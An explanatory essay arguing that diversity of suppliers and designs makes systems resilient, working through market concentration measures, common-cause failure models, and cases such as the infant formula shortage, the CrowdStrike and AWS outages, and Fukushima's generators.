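# Monopoly, single suppliers and systemic fragility: the case for diversity as a source of resilience

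## The argument for diversity and the terms it uses

A monopoly is a market with one supplier, and an oligopoly is a market with a few. The usual complaint about both is that they let sellers raise prices. Another is that if everybody buys from one supplier, runs one design or takes orders from one centre of control, a single failure can reach all of them at once. People who make this second complaint generally recommend diversity, meaning several providers that do the same job differently enough to be less likely to fail together.

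The idea that diversity makes systems more resilient appears in many fields. Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, used a version of it to design a network that could survive the destruction of many of its stations. Plant breeders know it from crop disease. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, used it to criticize Microsoft's dominance of desktop software, and Andrew Haldane and Robert May later applied ecologists' thinking about it to banks. The monopoly critic Barry Lynn (2012), in *Built to Break*, used it to argue against lax competition law.

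### Concentration and centralisation

Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers account for most of what everyone uses. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, works through a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent:

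30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

A single firm scores 100², or 10,000, the maximum. Ten equal firms score 1,000, as in the imaginary widget industry of the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. Squaring gives big firms disproportionate weight. If the two smaller firms in the market of four merged, the score would rise from 2,600 to 3,400. American competition authorities regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power, and this one would add 800. The thresholds come from 2023 guidelines, which the second Trump administration decided to keep, according to The Global Legal Post.

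The index divided by 10,000 is the chance that two purchases picked at random came from the same supplier, here 26 per cent. Ecologists apply the same formula to species and call it the Simpson index, as Stirling (2007) points out in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*. The formula uses only the firms' shares, so the score stays at 2,600 whether the four firms have nothing in common or run identical machinery on the same flood plain.

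Centralisation is the routing of decisions or flows through one point, whoever owns it. The internet's system of names is an example. Anyone can run a local server that looks names up, but all of these servers rely on one agreed list at the root, because a name has to lead to the same place everywhere. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, uses the word more narrowly, for cases where one party or a small group has exclusive power to observe, control or profit from some function of the internet. Nottingham treats a cut cable or a dead server as a separate and better understood problem. Engineers describe that problem as a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone stops the whole system. In an interview with ProMarket, Lynn argued that concentration creates "multiple single points of failure".

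### Resilience, redundancy and diversity

A resilient system keeps working through a failure or recovers from it quickly. The White House (2022) used the term in the second sense when discussing supply chains. It blamed the loss of resilience partly on firms that had cut their excess capacity, meaning both extra inventory and staff with the time and skill to solve problems.

Redundancy means having more units than normal operation needs, so that one can fail without stopping the service. In the *redundancy* entry (2014) of Electropedia, an international dictionary of electrical engineering, the units can be "identical or diverse", as long as any one of them can do the job whatever state the others are in.

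Two identical pumps provide redundancy, but if both contain bearings from the same bad batch, both may seize in the same week. This is a common-cause failure, in which several units fail from one shared cause. Correlated failure is the wider statistical term for units failing together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Engineers use diversity to guard against failures like that of the bad bearings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as having redundant systems with different attributes, chosen to make common-cause failure less likely. The attributes can be working principles, manufacturers, design teams or physical methods. For instance, a plant might have one safety system that acts on a pressure limit and another that acts on a temperature limit. The definition in Electropedia's *diversity* (2014) is broader and covers any two different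 ways of reaching the same objective.

A monoculture is the opposite extreme, a population in which nearly all members share one design and so share its weaknesses. The word comes from biology. Rosenzweig (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, calls this condition "herd vulnerability". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law found no agreed measurement or threshold for deciding when an organisation's computers count as a monoculture, and observed that people mostly rely on knowing one when they see it.

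### Ownership, design, location and control

In everyday use, "concentration" covers four conditions that need not occur together. Ownership is concentrated when a few firms hold most of the market, which is what the HHI normally measures. Design is concentrated when most units share the same plans, parts or program.

Location matters when the same flood or government could disrupt many units at once. In September 1999 an earthquake in Taiwan interrupted production at chipmakers responsible for 40 per cent of the world's memory chips, and the spot price of computer memory rose fivefold, according to Sheffi and Lynn's *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* (2014). The factories were sound, by Lynn's account, and exports resumed as soon as workers restored power to the airports.

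Control is the easiest of the four to overlook. Large cloud-computing companies spread their machines over many sites and keep many spares, so the failure of one machine can't bring them down. But Nottingham observes that such a company generally runs one codebase on a limited range of hardware, all managed through one control system. A fault in any of these could spread to every site.

A market with a higher HHI can be more resilient to technical failures than one with a lower HHI. For example, if one company supplies all the electricity on an island, the market's HHI is 10,000. But if the company has four power stations of different types, far apart, each producing a quarter of the total, a design fault in one type would cut the island's supply by only a quarter. A market of ten rival carmakers of equal size has an HHI of 1,000, but if all ten buy the same valve from the same factory, a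 fire there would stop them all. The monopoly may not be more resilient to other kinds of failure. Sheffi and Lynn list strikes, sabotage, financial trouble and cyberattacks among the things that can shut a company down even if it has several plants.

Both cases occur in practice. RIPE NCC's *K-root* describes one of the internet's 13 root name servers, which has a single operator but runs three different programs, BIND, Knot and NSD, across its machines. According to Zwart, this reduces the potential impact of a newly discovered flaw in any one program. RIPE NCC could add the extra programs with little extra work because it had automated the configuration of its servers with a single set of tools. Design became more diverse but control stayed in one place, so a bad instruction sent through those tools could presumably reach machines running all three programs. Diversity among the separate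 organisations that run the root servers gives some protection against this. The Root Server Operators' *2026 External Diversity Report* (2026) lists four automation tools in use among them.

The car industry had a similar case in Riken, a Japanese manufacturer of piston rings. On 16 July 2007 an earthquake damaged its works in Kashiwazaki. Riken supplied Toyota, Honda, Nissan, Mazda, Suzuki, Mitsubishi and the maker of Subaru, according to WardsAuto's *Japanese Production Affected by Powerful Quake*. Within days Toyota was halting work at 12 domestic plants, and Honda announced stoppages at its own factories, naming the Riken plant as the main reason. The part cost $1.50 or $3 (Lynn has published both figures). All 12 Japanese carmakers lost output. The Japan Times Weekly's *Automakers resume production* (2007) estimates the total loss at more than 110,000 vehicles, compared with about 40,000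 after the much more destructive Kobe earthquake of 1995. Riken was running again within about a week.

Lynn compares this with a 1997 fire at Aisin Seiki, Toyota's only source of a brake valve. Toyota had to close its main production operation within hours and fell some 70,000 vehicles short, but no other carmaker stopped, because the big Japanese firms generally refused to share suppliers at the time. Toyota already held almost no stock in 1997, so Lynn concludes that more carmakers stopped after the earthquake because component-making had become concentrated, not because inventories were thin. Two incidents are limited evidence for this conclusion. The earthquake stopped more firms at once, but Toyota's own shortfall was smaller than in the fire, at about 55,000 vehicles.

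The HHI could have given warning for the rings, though not for cars. WardsAuto reports that Riken was thought to hold about 70 per cent of the Japanese market for seal rings, and a share of 70 per cent contributes 4,900 points by itself. In practice, it is hard to know which component to look at. Three days after the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, General Motors had identified 390 part numbers at risk. Sheffi and Lynn report that the count had reached 5,850 eleven weeks later, because the company did not know who supplied its suppliers' suppliers.

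### The premises

With these terms in hand, the argument for diversity comes down to six premises and a conclusion.

1. Any supplier or design can fail in unforeseen ways. If people could list every failure in advance, it might be cheaper to perfect one design than to maintain several. This is why Stirling connects the value of diversity with ignorance and surprise.

2. If everyone depends on that supplier or design, its failure reaches everyone. The dependence can be indirect and unknown to the people who have it, as at General Motors.

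3. Losses grow faster than the share that fails at once. Such a loss is convex: two failures at the same time cost more than twice as much as one.

4. Alternatives fail at least partly at different times. For Baran this was something the planner had to bring about, by choosing spare elements so that disturbances hit each of them more or less independently. Where that fully succeeds, each added element multiplies the protection. If every unit has one chance in ten of being down, two are down together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand.

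5. Survivors can take over the work soon enough. This requires spare capacity, meaning output that the surviving suppliers can add in time. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the only American plant making Folgers coffee, production stopped for three weeks and competitors filled the gap. When a labour dispute closed 29 ports on the American West Coast for ten days in 2002, the ports of Canada and Mexico could not absorb the traffic, and many of the ships were too big for the Panama Canal. Both cases come from Sheffi and Lynn.

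6. Diversity costs less than the loss it avoids. It is seldom free. Stirling points out that diversifying on purpose means choosing some options that would otherwise rank lower, and often giving up economies of scale and common standards as well. Rosenzweig explains the uniformity of office computing by cost, since one system is cheaper to maintain and to train people on. Toyota's managers did this sum after the Aisin fire and decided to keep relying on single plants, because the savings outweighed what the shutdown had cost them.

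Conclusion: diversity is worth keeping.

The argument depends heavily on its third premise, that losses are convex, as a small calculation shows. If everybody uses one design, and it has a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, the expected share of service lost is 10 per cent. If four designs each serve a quarter of the users, with the same chance of failure and independent failures, the expected share lost is still 10 per cent. The chance that everything fails drops from one in ten to one in ten thousand, but the chance that something fails rises from 10 per cent to about 34 per cent. If harm is proportional to the share lost, and nobody can take over the lost work, diversity brings no gain on average. If harm grows with the square of the share, so that losing everything is sixteen times as bad as losing a quarter, expected harm falls by about two thirds. Spare capacity improves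 the result further, and can make diversity worthwhile even where harm is only proportional, because when one design fails the other three can serve some of its users.

Nothing so far concerns how a society comes to have diverse providers. The usual answer is a further claim, which needs its own number because a person can accept the first six premises and reject it:

7. Competition between providers supplies the diversity.

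In testimony to the United States Senate, Lynn (2024) asked for firm antimonopoly rules that would almost automatically prevent dangerous concentrations of industrial and computing capacity, and presented resilience as the result. Lynn's earlier *Built to Break* argued that American enforcement once aimed to keep at least three or four firms making any given product, and that shared suppliers like Riken spread after the United States, and later Japan, relaxed their rules. But diversity can also come from an operator that chooses it, as RIPE NCC did, or from a large customer. Rosenzweig wants American government agencies to buy their communications software from more than one provider, which would not require breaking up any company.

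## How one supplier's failure becomes everyone's

When a supplier stops, its customers use up whatever is in store and then look for someone else to buy from. In any given week,

shortage = output lost − stocks used − extra output from other suppliers

and the shortage goes on until the supplier recovers or the customers have switched to something else.

Suppose a country's hospitals use 100 crates of a drug every week. One big plant makes 40 of them and several smaller plants make the other 60. Warehouses hold another 120 crates. The smaller plants can together make 15 more crates a week, but they need four weeks to hire staff and set up new lines. Then the big plant floods and stays shut for 20 weeks. For the first three weeks, the warehouses supply the missing 40 crates a week. In the fourth week the warehouses are empty and the hospitals are 40 crates short. From the fifth week the smaller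 plants send their extra 15 crates, which leaves the hospitals 25 crates short each week for the remaining 16 weeks. The total shortage is 40 + 16 × 25 = 440 crates.

If the flooded plant had made only 10 crates a week, there would have been no shortage. The warehouses would have supplied 40 crates over the first four weeks, and the other plants would have covered everything after that. Four plants of that size could flood in four different years without causing a shortage, as long as the warehouses had time to refill. If all four flooded in the same week, the hospitals would again be 440 crates short. The shortage grows faster than the lost production, so the losses are convex, as premise 3 requires, even if every missing crate does the same harm.

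Some services, such as email, can't be stockpiled, so when a provider fails, the market immediately loses that provider's entire share of supply. Rivals' spare capacity helps only if customers can switch to it before the provider recovers.

### Infant formula and intravenous fluids

On 17 February 2022, Abbott Nutrition recalled several powdered infant formulas made at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after reports of bacterial contamination. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told parents the same day not to use them. Widespread supply disruptions began shortly afterwards, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report quoted in *The FTC's wishy-washy report on infant formula disruptions* by the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2024). The Food & Environment Reporting Network (FERN) describes shortages that continued across the country throughout the year.

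Abbott had 27 per cent of the American infant formula market in 2022, according to Just Food's *FTC urges regulators to boost competition in US infant formula market*. The country probably relied on Abbott more than that before the recall, since the plant was shut for part of the year. Even so, Abbott's share seems modest for a company whose recall caused a national shortage. One reason for the shortage was that there were few other makers, chiefly Mead Johnson, Nestlé and Perrigo.

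Another reason is the way the government buys formula. A federal programme called WIC pays for food for low-income mothers and young children, and each state's WIC agency generally contracts with a single formula maker. In a state with an Abbott contract, families in the programme depended almost completely on Abbott, whatever its national share. The FTC concluded, in a passage FERN quotes, that such contracts make it more likely that a single contamination or accident will seriously disrupt supply. The Department of Agriculture responded to the recall by loosening the programme's rules, which made it easier for families to switch but did not increase the supply of formula.

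Other countries had formula to spare, but it took months to arrive. Kendal, a manufacturer in the north of England, expected to ship about 2 million cans at first, according to HBW Insight's *US Formula Industry Gets FTC's Antitrust Attention*. They were due in American stores from June, more than three months after the recall. Supply improved as imports came in and Abbott restarted the plant in the summer.

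The infant formula shortage is mixed evidence for premise 1, that suppliers fail in unforeseen ways. According to the National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024), a former employee told the FDA in September 2021, five months before the recall, of a possible link between bacterial infections and formula from the Sturgis plant. So at least one person had foreseen the trouble. But the warning was about hygiene at one plant, and acting on it sooner would still have meant finding another source for all that formula.

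Hurricane Helene disrupted a much larger share of a market in late September 2024, when it damaged a Baxter plant in North Cove, North Carolina. The plant made intravenous (IV) fluids, the saline, sugar solution and sterile water that hospitals use to hydrate patients and deliver drugs. According to Reuters, it produced 1.5 million bags a day, 60 per cent of the American supply.

Baxter rationed its supplies, and by 9 October it was filling 60 per cent of its customers' usual orders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Baxter International releases first IV solutions manufactured at hurricane-hit NC facility*. If its rivals were shipping their normal amounts, American hospitals as a whole were getting roughly three quarters of the fluids they normally used (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76). Hospitals cut back on elective procedures. By November about 86 per cent of healthcare providers were reporting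 shortages, according to Medical Device Network, noticeably more than Baxter's 60 per cent share of the market. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of providers and the other a share of fluid supply, but one would expect some spillover when rationed customers seek fluids from rivals who have their own customers to serve.

The first help came largely from Baxter itself. It drew on nine of its plants around the world, and the FDA temporarily allowed imports of their products, according to AABB's *Updates From Baxter, FDA Address Hurricane Helene's Impact on IV Solutions* (2024). Although ownership of the American supply was highly concentrated, Baxter had factories in places the hurricane didn't reach. By 21 November, two production lines at North Cove were running again, with about half the plant's old capacity, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Baxter releases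 first batch of 1-liter IV solutions post-hurricane*. Two rivals, Fresenius and B. Braun, also increased production while Baxter was down, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025).

The FDA declared the saline shortage over on 8 August 2025, though some other IV fluids were still short, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA announces end to IV saline solution shortage* (2025). DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Baxter Provides Update on North Carolina Mfg Facility Damaged by Hurricane Helene* reports that the FDA had listed ordinary saline as in shortage since June 2018, more than six years before Hurricane Helene. Sterile water for injection had been on the list since 2021 and two sugar solutions since 2022. News reports nevertheless described the August 2025 announcement as the end of nearly a year of disruption. The earlier listings make it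 hard to say how much of the shortage the hurricane caused, or what exactly ended in August 2025. They also help explain why rivals could not simply fill the gap. The market was already short of several of these fluids when its biggest plant flooded, so there can't have been much spare capacity.

### CrowdStrike, Amazon and Microsoft

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers running its software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file was meant to help collect data on possible new attack methods. It relied on a template with 21 input values, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) identifies this mismatch as the most prominent of several failings. The computers crashed, then crashed again after restarting.

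Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, as TechTarget reports. Yet it caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines, because CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, and many of the crashed machines did jobs that the rest of an organisation depended on, such as checking in airline passengers. Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

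CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but a computer that keeps crashing at startup may not run long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the recovery was more or less complete by then.

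Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest cloud-computing provider, with about 30 per cent of the world's cloud operations, according to PPC Land's *Amazon outage breaks the internet*. Late on 19 October 2025, software in its Northern Virginia region deleted every network address for DynamoDB, one of its databases. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program drew up plans for which machines the database's name should point to, and three independent copies of a second program put those plans into effect. One copy, running unusually slowly, overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out obsolete plans, then deleted the old plan and all the database's addresses with it. None of the copies could repair the result, so engineers had to intervene.

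They restored the address in less than three hours, but the outage lasted about fourteen and a half because other AWS services depended on the database. One of them tracked the physical servers by checking each one every few minutes, and it gradually lost track of them while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, this service tried to re-register so many servers that the attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers held back incoming work, restarted selected machines and then spent hours clearing backlogs.

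Snapchat, Fortnite, Roblox, Coinbase and Robinhood all had trouble, and PPC Land reports that 142 AWS services were affected. Most of the failures, but not all, were in one region. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries with a common type of login in any region, because a defect sent every such login to Northern Virginia for checking. But customers who already kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies.

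On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, became unreachable for most users, and Teams and many other Microsoft 365 services failed to varying degrees. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, calls it the largest outage on Downdetector, a website that collects complaints from users, since Amazon's. It also lasted longer than Amazon's. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, it began at 16:20 UTC and ended at 16:10 the next day, with some further time to clear the backlog of email.

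Microsoft has more than 450 million paid commercial seats on this platform. People sent in over 7.7 million complaints within 60 hours, with at least a thousand from each of more than 90 countries and territories. In Britain, almost every National Health Service trust had email problems, some medical staff went back to paper records, and hospitals cancelled operations, including caesareans (Breese, 2026, *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*). New Zealand stopped processing visas. A county jail in Colorado stopped receiving the emails it needed to handle online bond payments, so anyone who wanted a prisoner released had to pay in person (Bickerton, 2026, *Microsoft Outage hits global operations*).

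The cause was a flaw in an update that Microsoft had installed in July on its gateway servers, the machines that direct traffic into Microsoft 365. The update had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months. But the tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the flaw was worse on newer machines with more (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). According to Microsoft (2026), the flaw was exposed when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had been shifted onto the Exchange gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. The company says its servers would normally have coped with this combination.

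Once a few servers had stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then hit the same flaw. At the lowest point, reached within two hours, more than 80 per cent of servers were unresponsive. This counts against premise 5, because the surviving servers did take over the work and failed as a result.

The software cases support premise 1 better than the formula case does. All three companies had invested heavily in preventing failures, and two of the flaws had gone unnoticed in working systems until an unusual combination of events triggered them. Premise 2 also holds up, but a supplier's market share was a poor predictor of how far its failure would spread. CrowdStrike ran on a tiny share of Windows machines, and Abbott had nearly all of the WIC trade in some states, which its share of the whole formula market didn't show.

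### Repairing a factory and repairing a program

The software outages lasted hours or days while the physical shortages lasted months, mainly because a software fix is usually easy to copy once it exists. Engineers at AWS had to correct one record, whereas Baxter needed about eight weeks to get its first large bags of fluid out of the damaged plant and then had to make every further bag.

Recovery was still delayed. Microsoft's engineers had to write a new correction because the flaw was months old and their usual tools for undoing recent changes did not work. Many of CrowdStrike's customers found that their broken machines could not receive its correction. A large system may also struggle to restart after the original fault is gone. When Microsoft's servers came back online, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again.

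The length of an outage also determines who can help. Baxter's lasted long enough for the FDA to approve imports and for rivals to raise production. Microsoft's was over in a day, and a hospital can't move thousands of mailboxes to another provider in a day, even one with spare capacity. Google's email service worked throughout. Complaints about it on Downdetector rose to more than 40 times the normal level, but Kehoe thinks this was probably because people whose messages to Outlook users bounced assumed the problem was at their own end. People fell back on telephones, paper and turning up in person. For a short software outage, then, premise 5 depends mostly on what customers have set up beforehand, as the AWS customers with copies in other regions had.

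A software supplier can spread a fault as easily as a repair. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached millions of computers in under an hour and a half. After its outage, AWS switched off the faulty DynamoDB automation worldwide, which suggests that its other regions had the same flaw but hadn't triggered it. Physical damage to a cloud provider tends to stay in one place. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that drone strikes damaged several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. AWS couldn't repair the buildings with a software update, but its other data centres were intact and customers moved their work to them.

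A failure at one building can still disrupt several businesses. In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of the three sites in Google's London region. Google's services there had problems for about six hours, affecting businesses including Royal Mail, HSBC and Lloyds Bank.

### Whether the cases are typical

All of these cases are well known because they went badly, which makes them a biased sample. The public record is also biased toward large failures. AWS promises to publish a report on a failure only when the effect on customers is broad and significant. If a small hosting company's customers lose their websites for an afternoon, there is probably no public report.

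This limits what the cases can prove. They show that one supplier's failure can reach a large part of a country or the world, and some of the routes it takes, but not how often suppliers fail or what fraction of failures end in a shortage. They are also likely to make premise 5 look weaker than it is. When competitors fill a gap quickly, there is no shortage and no inquiry, so the successes are easy to miss. The coffee makers who covered for Folgers after Hurricane Katrina are one of the few documented examples.

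A better objection is that big suppliers may fail less often than small ones. This is quite plausible, because a company the size of Microsoft can afford specialists, round-the-clock monitoring and many sites, while a small firm's mail server may depend on one technician who is sometimes away. If so, breaking up a large provider could cause more failures in total.

There seem to be no public figures that compare the failure rates of large and small providers on equal terms. Downdetector counts complaints, so a service with a hundred times as many users will tend to produce a hundred times as many reports of the same fault. The Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, which Haranas cites, found that 57 per cent of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, but that figure doesn't measure frequency or separate large operators from small ones. AWS's older reports give a hint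 about frequency. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure of the same database in the same region, in September 2015, ten years before the recent one. But AWS only commits to keeping these reports available for five years, so two failures in a decade may be an undercount.

Without proper data, a hypothetical example can still show what a comparison between shared and separate email systems would depend on. Microsoft's outage lasted just under 24 hours, or about 0.27 per cent of a year. If a thousand hospitals all used one email provider that was down for 24 hours a year, together they would lose 24,000 hours of email. If each ran its own server less competently and was without email for 48 hours a year, they would lose 48,000 hours. The average hospital would therefore be without email for half as long with the big provider.

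The two arrangements differ in how many hospitals lose email at once. With separate servers that fail at random times, five or six of the thousand are without email at any given moment, and most of them will have a working neighbour that can take urgent cases or pass on messages. When the shared provider fails, all thousand lose email together, so none has a working neighbour. If working hospitals can make up for more than half of what a hospital loses when its email is down, separate servers cause less loss overall, even though they fail twice as much. At nine tenths, the remaining loss is equivalent to 4,800 hours, a fifth of the loss with the shared provider.

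So even solid evidence that large providers are more reliable would not settle whether everyone should use the same one. Such evidence would be enough for a hospital that cares only about its own email, which may partly explain why so many organisations end up with the same supplier. The sum also holds only if the thousand separate servers fail at different times. If they all ran the same mail program, one bad update could take down most of them in the same night.

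## Backup units and failures with a common cause

Anyone who keeps a backup is relying on it not to fail at the same time as the original. Reliability engineers have worked out how much protection a backup gives, and how much of that protection is lost when both units can fail for the same reason.

### Parts in series and in parallel

Suppose a part has a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. Parts are in series when the system needs all of them. Ten such parts in series all work with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the system fails nearly 10 per cent of the time. Parts are in parallel when any one of them is enough. The system then fails only if every part fails, which for two parts has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

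The same parts can be in parallel for one purpose and in series for another. If a pipe has two valves, one after the other, either can stop a leak, but both have to open before water can flow. If each valve has a 1 per cent chance of jamming open and a 1 per cent chance of jamming shut, adding the second valve cuts the chance of an unstoppable leak from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent but nearly doubles the chance of a blocked pipe.

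Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the failures are independent. The simplest way to drop that assumption is the beta-factor model. It splits each unit's failure probability into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one unit alone. For n identical units in parallel, the chance that all of them fail is then approximately

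((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this gives:

| Identical units | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000501 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.000500 |

The second unit is still well worth buying, since it makes total failure about 17 times less likely. The third reduces the remaining risk by only 15 per cent, and the fourth by less than 0.2 per cent. Adding identical units can never bring the probability of total failure below βQ, here 0.0005. Two units with β at 0.025 would fail together with probability 0.00035, which is lower than the probability for a hundred units with β at 0.05.

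The floor arises partly because the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. In practice it may disable two units out of three. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore uses the more detailed alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often a failure involves exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), an NRC handbook for its analysts, describes the beta-factor model as still useful when data are scarce.

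*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) pools data on all kinds of equipment at American nuclear plants from 1997 to 2015. It estimates a 2 per cent chance that a failure in a pair disables both units, and about a 0.5 per cent chance that a failure in a group of three disables all three. If Q is still 0.01, a pair would fail together with a probability of about 0.0003, and a group of three with a probability of about 0.00005. The third unit therefore cuts the risk to about a sixth, a much larger reduction than the beta-factor model suggests but much smaller than the hundredfold reduction that independence would give.

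### What diesel generators share

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most plants need electricity to pump cooling water through it. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators supply the power. Plants test these generators regularly and report the failures, so the data on how often they fail together is unusually good.

*Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) uses the NRC's data to put the chance that one generator fails to start at about 0.0022. The probability that a shared cause stops both generators in a pair from starting is about 0.00002, compared with about 0.000005 for coincidence alone. Shared causes are therefore about four times as likely as coincidence to stop both from starting, even though they account for only about 0.9 per cent of each generator's failures, far below the 5 per cent in the worked example.

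These numbers are less certain than they look. The data for 2006 to 2020 contain only one common-cause failure to start, so the estimate relies heavily on experience with other equipment. It also depends on whether plants test their generators together or in turn. Degonish's figures for the shared-cause probability range from about 0.000013 to 0.000032 under different assumptions about testing.

Other equipment is much more likely to fail together. Ma and Kvarfordt's estimates are highest for travelling screens, which keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. When extreme conditions clog one screen of a pair, there is about a 15 per cent chance that they clog both.

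Extra generators seem to help, though far less than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would suggest. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, modelled the emergency power systems of 93 American reactors over a 24-hour emergency. The average probability of failure was 0.0030 at plants that needed one of two power sources to work, 0.0013 at those that needed one of three, and 0.00045 at those that needed one of four or more. The plants differ in other ways, so the extra generators may not explain the whole difference.

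Two units can fail from one cause only if something connects them both to it. Engineers call this a coupling factor. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* lists design, manufacturing quality, maintenance, operation and environment as such factors. Two generators may have the same badly designed fuel pump, be serviced from the same faulty manual, or stand in the same room when a pipe bursts.

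*Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) counted 25 common-cause failures of emergency diesel generators in the NRC's database. Design was the coupling factor in 14 of them, maintenance in eight and environment in three. But the most frequent coupling factor isn't necessarily the strongest. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, across all types of equipment, failures with environmental causes were two to three times as likely as the average failure to involve other units.

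A shared cause can be hard to recognise because it may damage each unit differently. In one of the NRC's examples, poor control of maintenance procedures leads workers to set a switch wrongly on one valve, and could also lead them to install the packing wrongly on its twin. Checking the second valve's switch would then miss the problem. So when one unit fails, the NRC's analysts don't treat a successful test of the other as proof that the two were never at risk of failing together.

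Buying from two manufacturers may not prevent a common failure, because, as the NRC cautions, "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design". Even generators with different designs probably share a climate and a maintenance department, so NRC analysts usually put them in the same group when calculating common-cause risk. The Sequoyah plant in Tennessee had diverse cooling pumps, some driven by electric motors and others by steam turbines, but in 1998 pumps of both kinds failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. Separately written computer programs can also share mistakes.

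Putting distance between backup units helps more reliably. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* reviews 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 and, in a preliminary count, finds only ten that affected similar equipment at two reactors on the same site. Six of the ten involved strainers or screens in the water supply, which neighbouring reactors often draw from the same river or sea. In one of these, in April 2003, extreme conditions also disabled diesel generators at both reactors. The NRC leaves that event out of its estimates of common-cause rates, so those rates are a poor guide to what a major flood would do.

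### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors and 13 emergency diesel generators. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. One generator was down for maintenance, and the other 12 started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami about 14 metres high swept over the site, and only one generator kept running. If each generator had a one in a hundred chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing 11 out of 12 would have been less than one in a billion billion.

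Ten of the 13 generators relied on seawater for cooling. Most of these were in the basements of the turbine buildings, near the shore. The tsunami flooded basements and wrecked the seawater pumps, so even a seawater-cooled generator that stayed dry could not keep running.

The other three were cooled by air and didn't need the pumps. Two of them stood on the ground floor of a separate building and weren't flooded, but the switchgear that carried their power to the reactors was in the basement. A generator and its switchgear are in series, so flooding the switchgear made both generators useless.

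The last air-cooled generator served reactor 6. It stood in its own building, on ground about three metres higher than at reactors 1 to 4, and its switchgear also survived. Workers ran a cable from it to reactor 5 and eventually brought both reactors to a safe shutdown, whereas the fuel in reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

Without the difference in design that air cooling provided, the last generator would have stopped too. But two of the three air-cooled generators were still lost. The third saved reactors 5 and 6 because it also had a dry path for its power. The designers gave the plant many backups but didn't separate them from the one hazard that could reach nearly all of them.

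### How backups can make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra unit can do harm rather than merely fail to help. He was writing about security at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, when hiring more guards seemed an obvious precaution.

Like the valves in the pipe, people guarding nuclear material are in parallel against break-ins but in series against theft with inside help. More guards make it harder for outsiders to break in, but each guard might also help to steal the material. If one guard in a thousand would do so, a force of 20 has about a 2 per cent chance of including one, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10 per cent chance.

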